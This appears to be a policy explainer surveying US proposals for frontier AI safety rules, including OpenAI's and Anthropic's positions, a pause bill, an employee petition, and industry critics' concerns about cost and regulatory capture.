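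OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. Lehane's proposals include common tests, independent assessments, incident reporting and shared measures of progress toward AI that improves itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* also lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates", though Lehane's essay does not say that a model must pass a test before release. He argues that Congress should pass an imperfect law now rather than wait for a perfect one, because models developed around the world will soon approach today's frontier. He says governments should set shared standards for when development must slow or stop, but he does not say who would enforce them against a company that disagreed.

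**Anthropic** supported SB 53 and has since proposed giving the government power to block unsafe models. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants companies to slow down enough to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm it. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes him as writing that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also proposes international agreements in stages, in which countries would first ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then agree to test models before release, and then limit how fast AI can improve itself. DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* reports that he thinks the hardest step would be an agreement to slow or pause AI development as a whole.

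Competitors that agree to slow down together could face antitrust problems. The Business Times says it is unclear whether enforcers would allow such an agreement, but OpenAI's Sam Altman says his company does not need to wait for an exemption to work on safety. A federal waiting period would avoid the question, because each company would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with its rivals.

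The Leadership Now Project, the business leaders' group, published its roadmap in November. Lau and colleagues list three demands: incident reporting, government authority to halt the release of catastrophically risky models, and rules on who pays for harm. These measures would be quicker to set up than a licensing system for auditors. But without tests or audits, the government would often learn about a danger only after an incident, and by then it could be too late to stop a model with open weights from spreading.

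**Supporters of a pause** reverse the usual order. The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would impose a pause before officials wrote any safety rules. They argue that waiting for incidents or for test methods to mature is too dangerous, because a country can't learn from a catastrophe it doesn't survive. The main objection is that foreign developers would carry on.

A petition called "Pacing the Frontier" is more moderate. Semafor reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed it, including Amodei and senior people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They want technical and legal tools that would allow more time to deal with emerging risks. Someone can support building those tools without thinking a pause is necessary now.

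Critics of new rules worry about cost or about who benefits. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned in March that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". Before the debate on 1 December, Broadband Breakfast asked which duties the industry would accept in exchange for limits on state laws. Others fear regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Lehane responds that the duties should apply only to a handful of well-funded laboratories, not startups. That would protect small companies from the cost, but those laboratories could still influence what the tests measure and which auditors qualify. If Congress wants the stages to start quickly, the office will have to rely heavily on the developers' expertise in its first year, so the office should publish every proposal they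 make about the rules.
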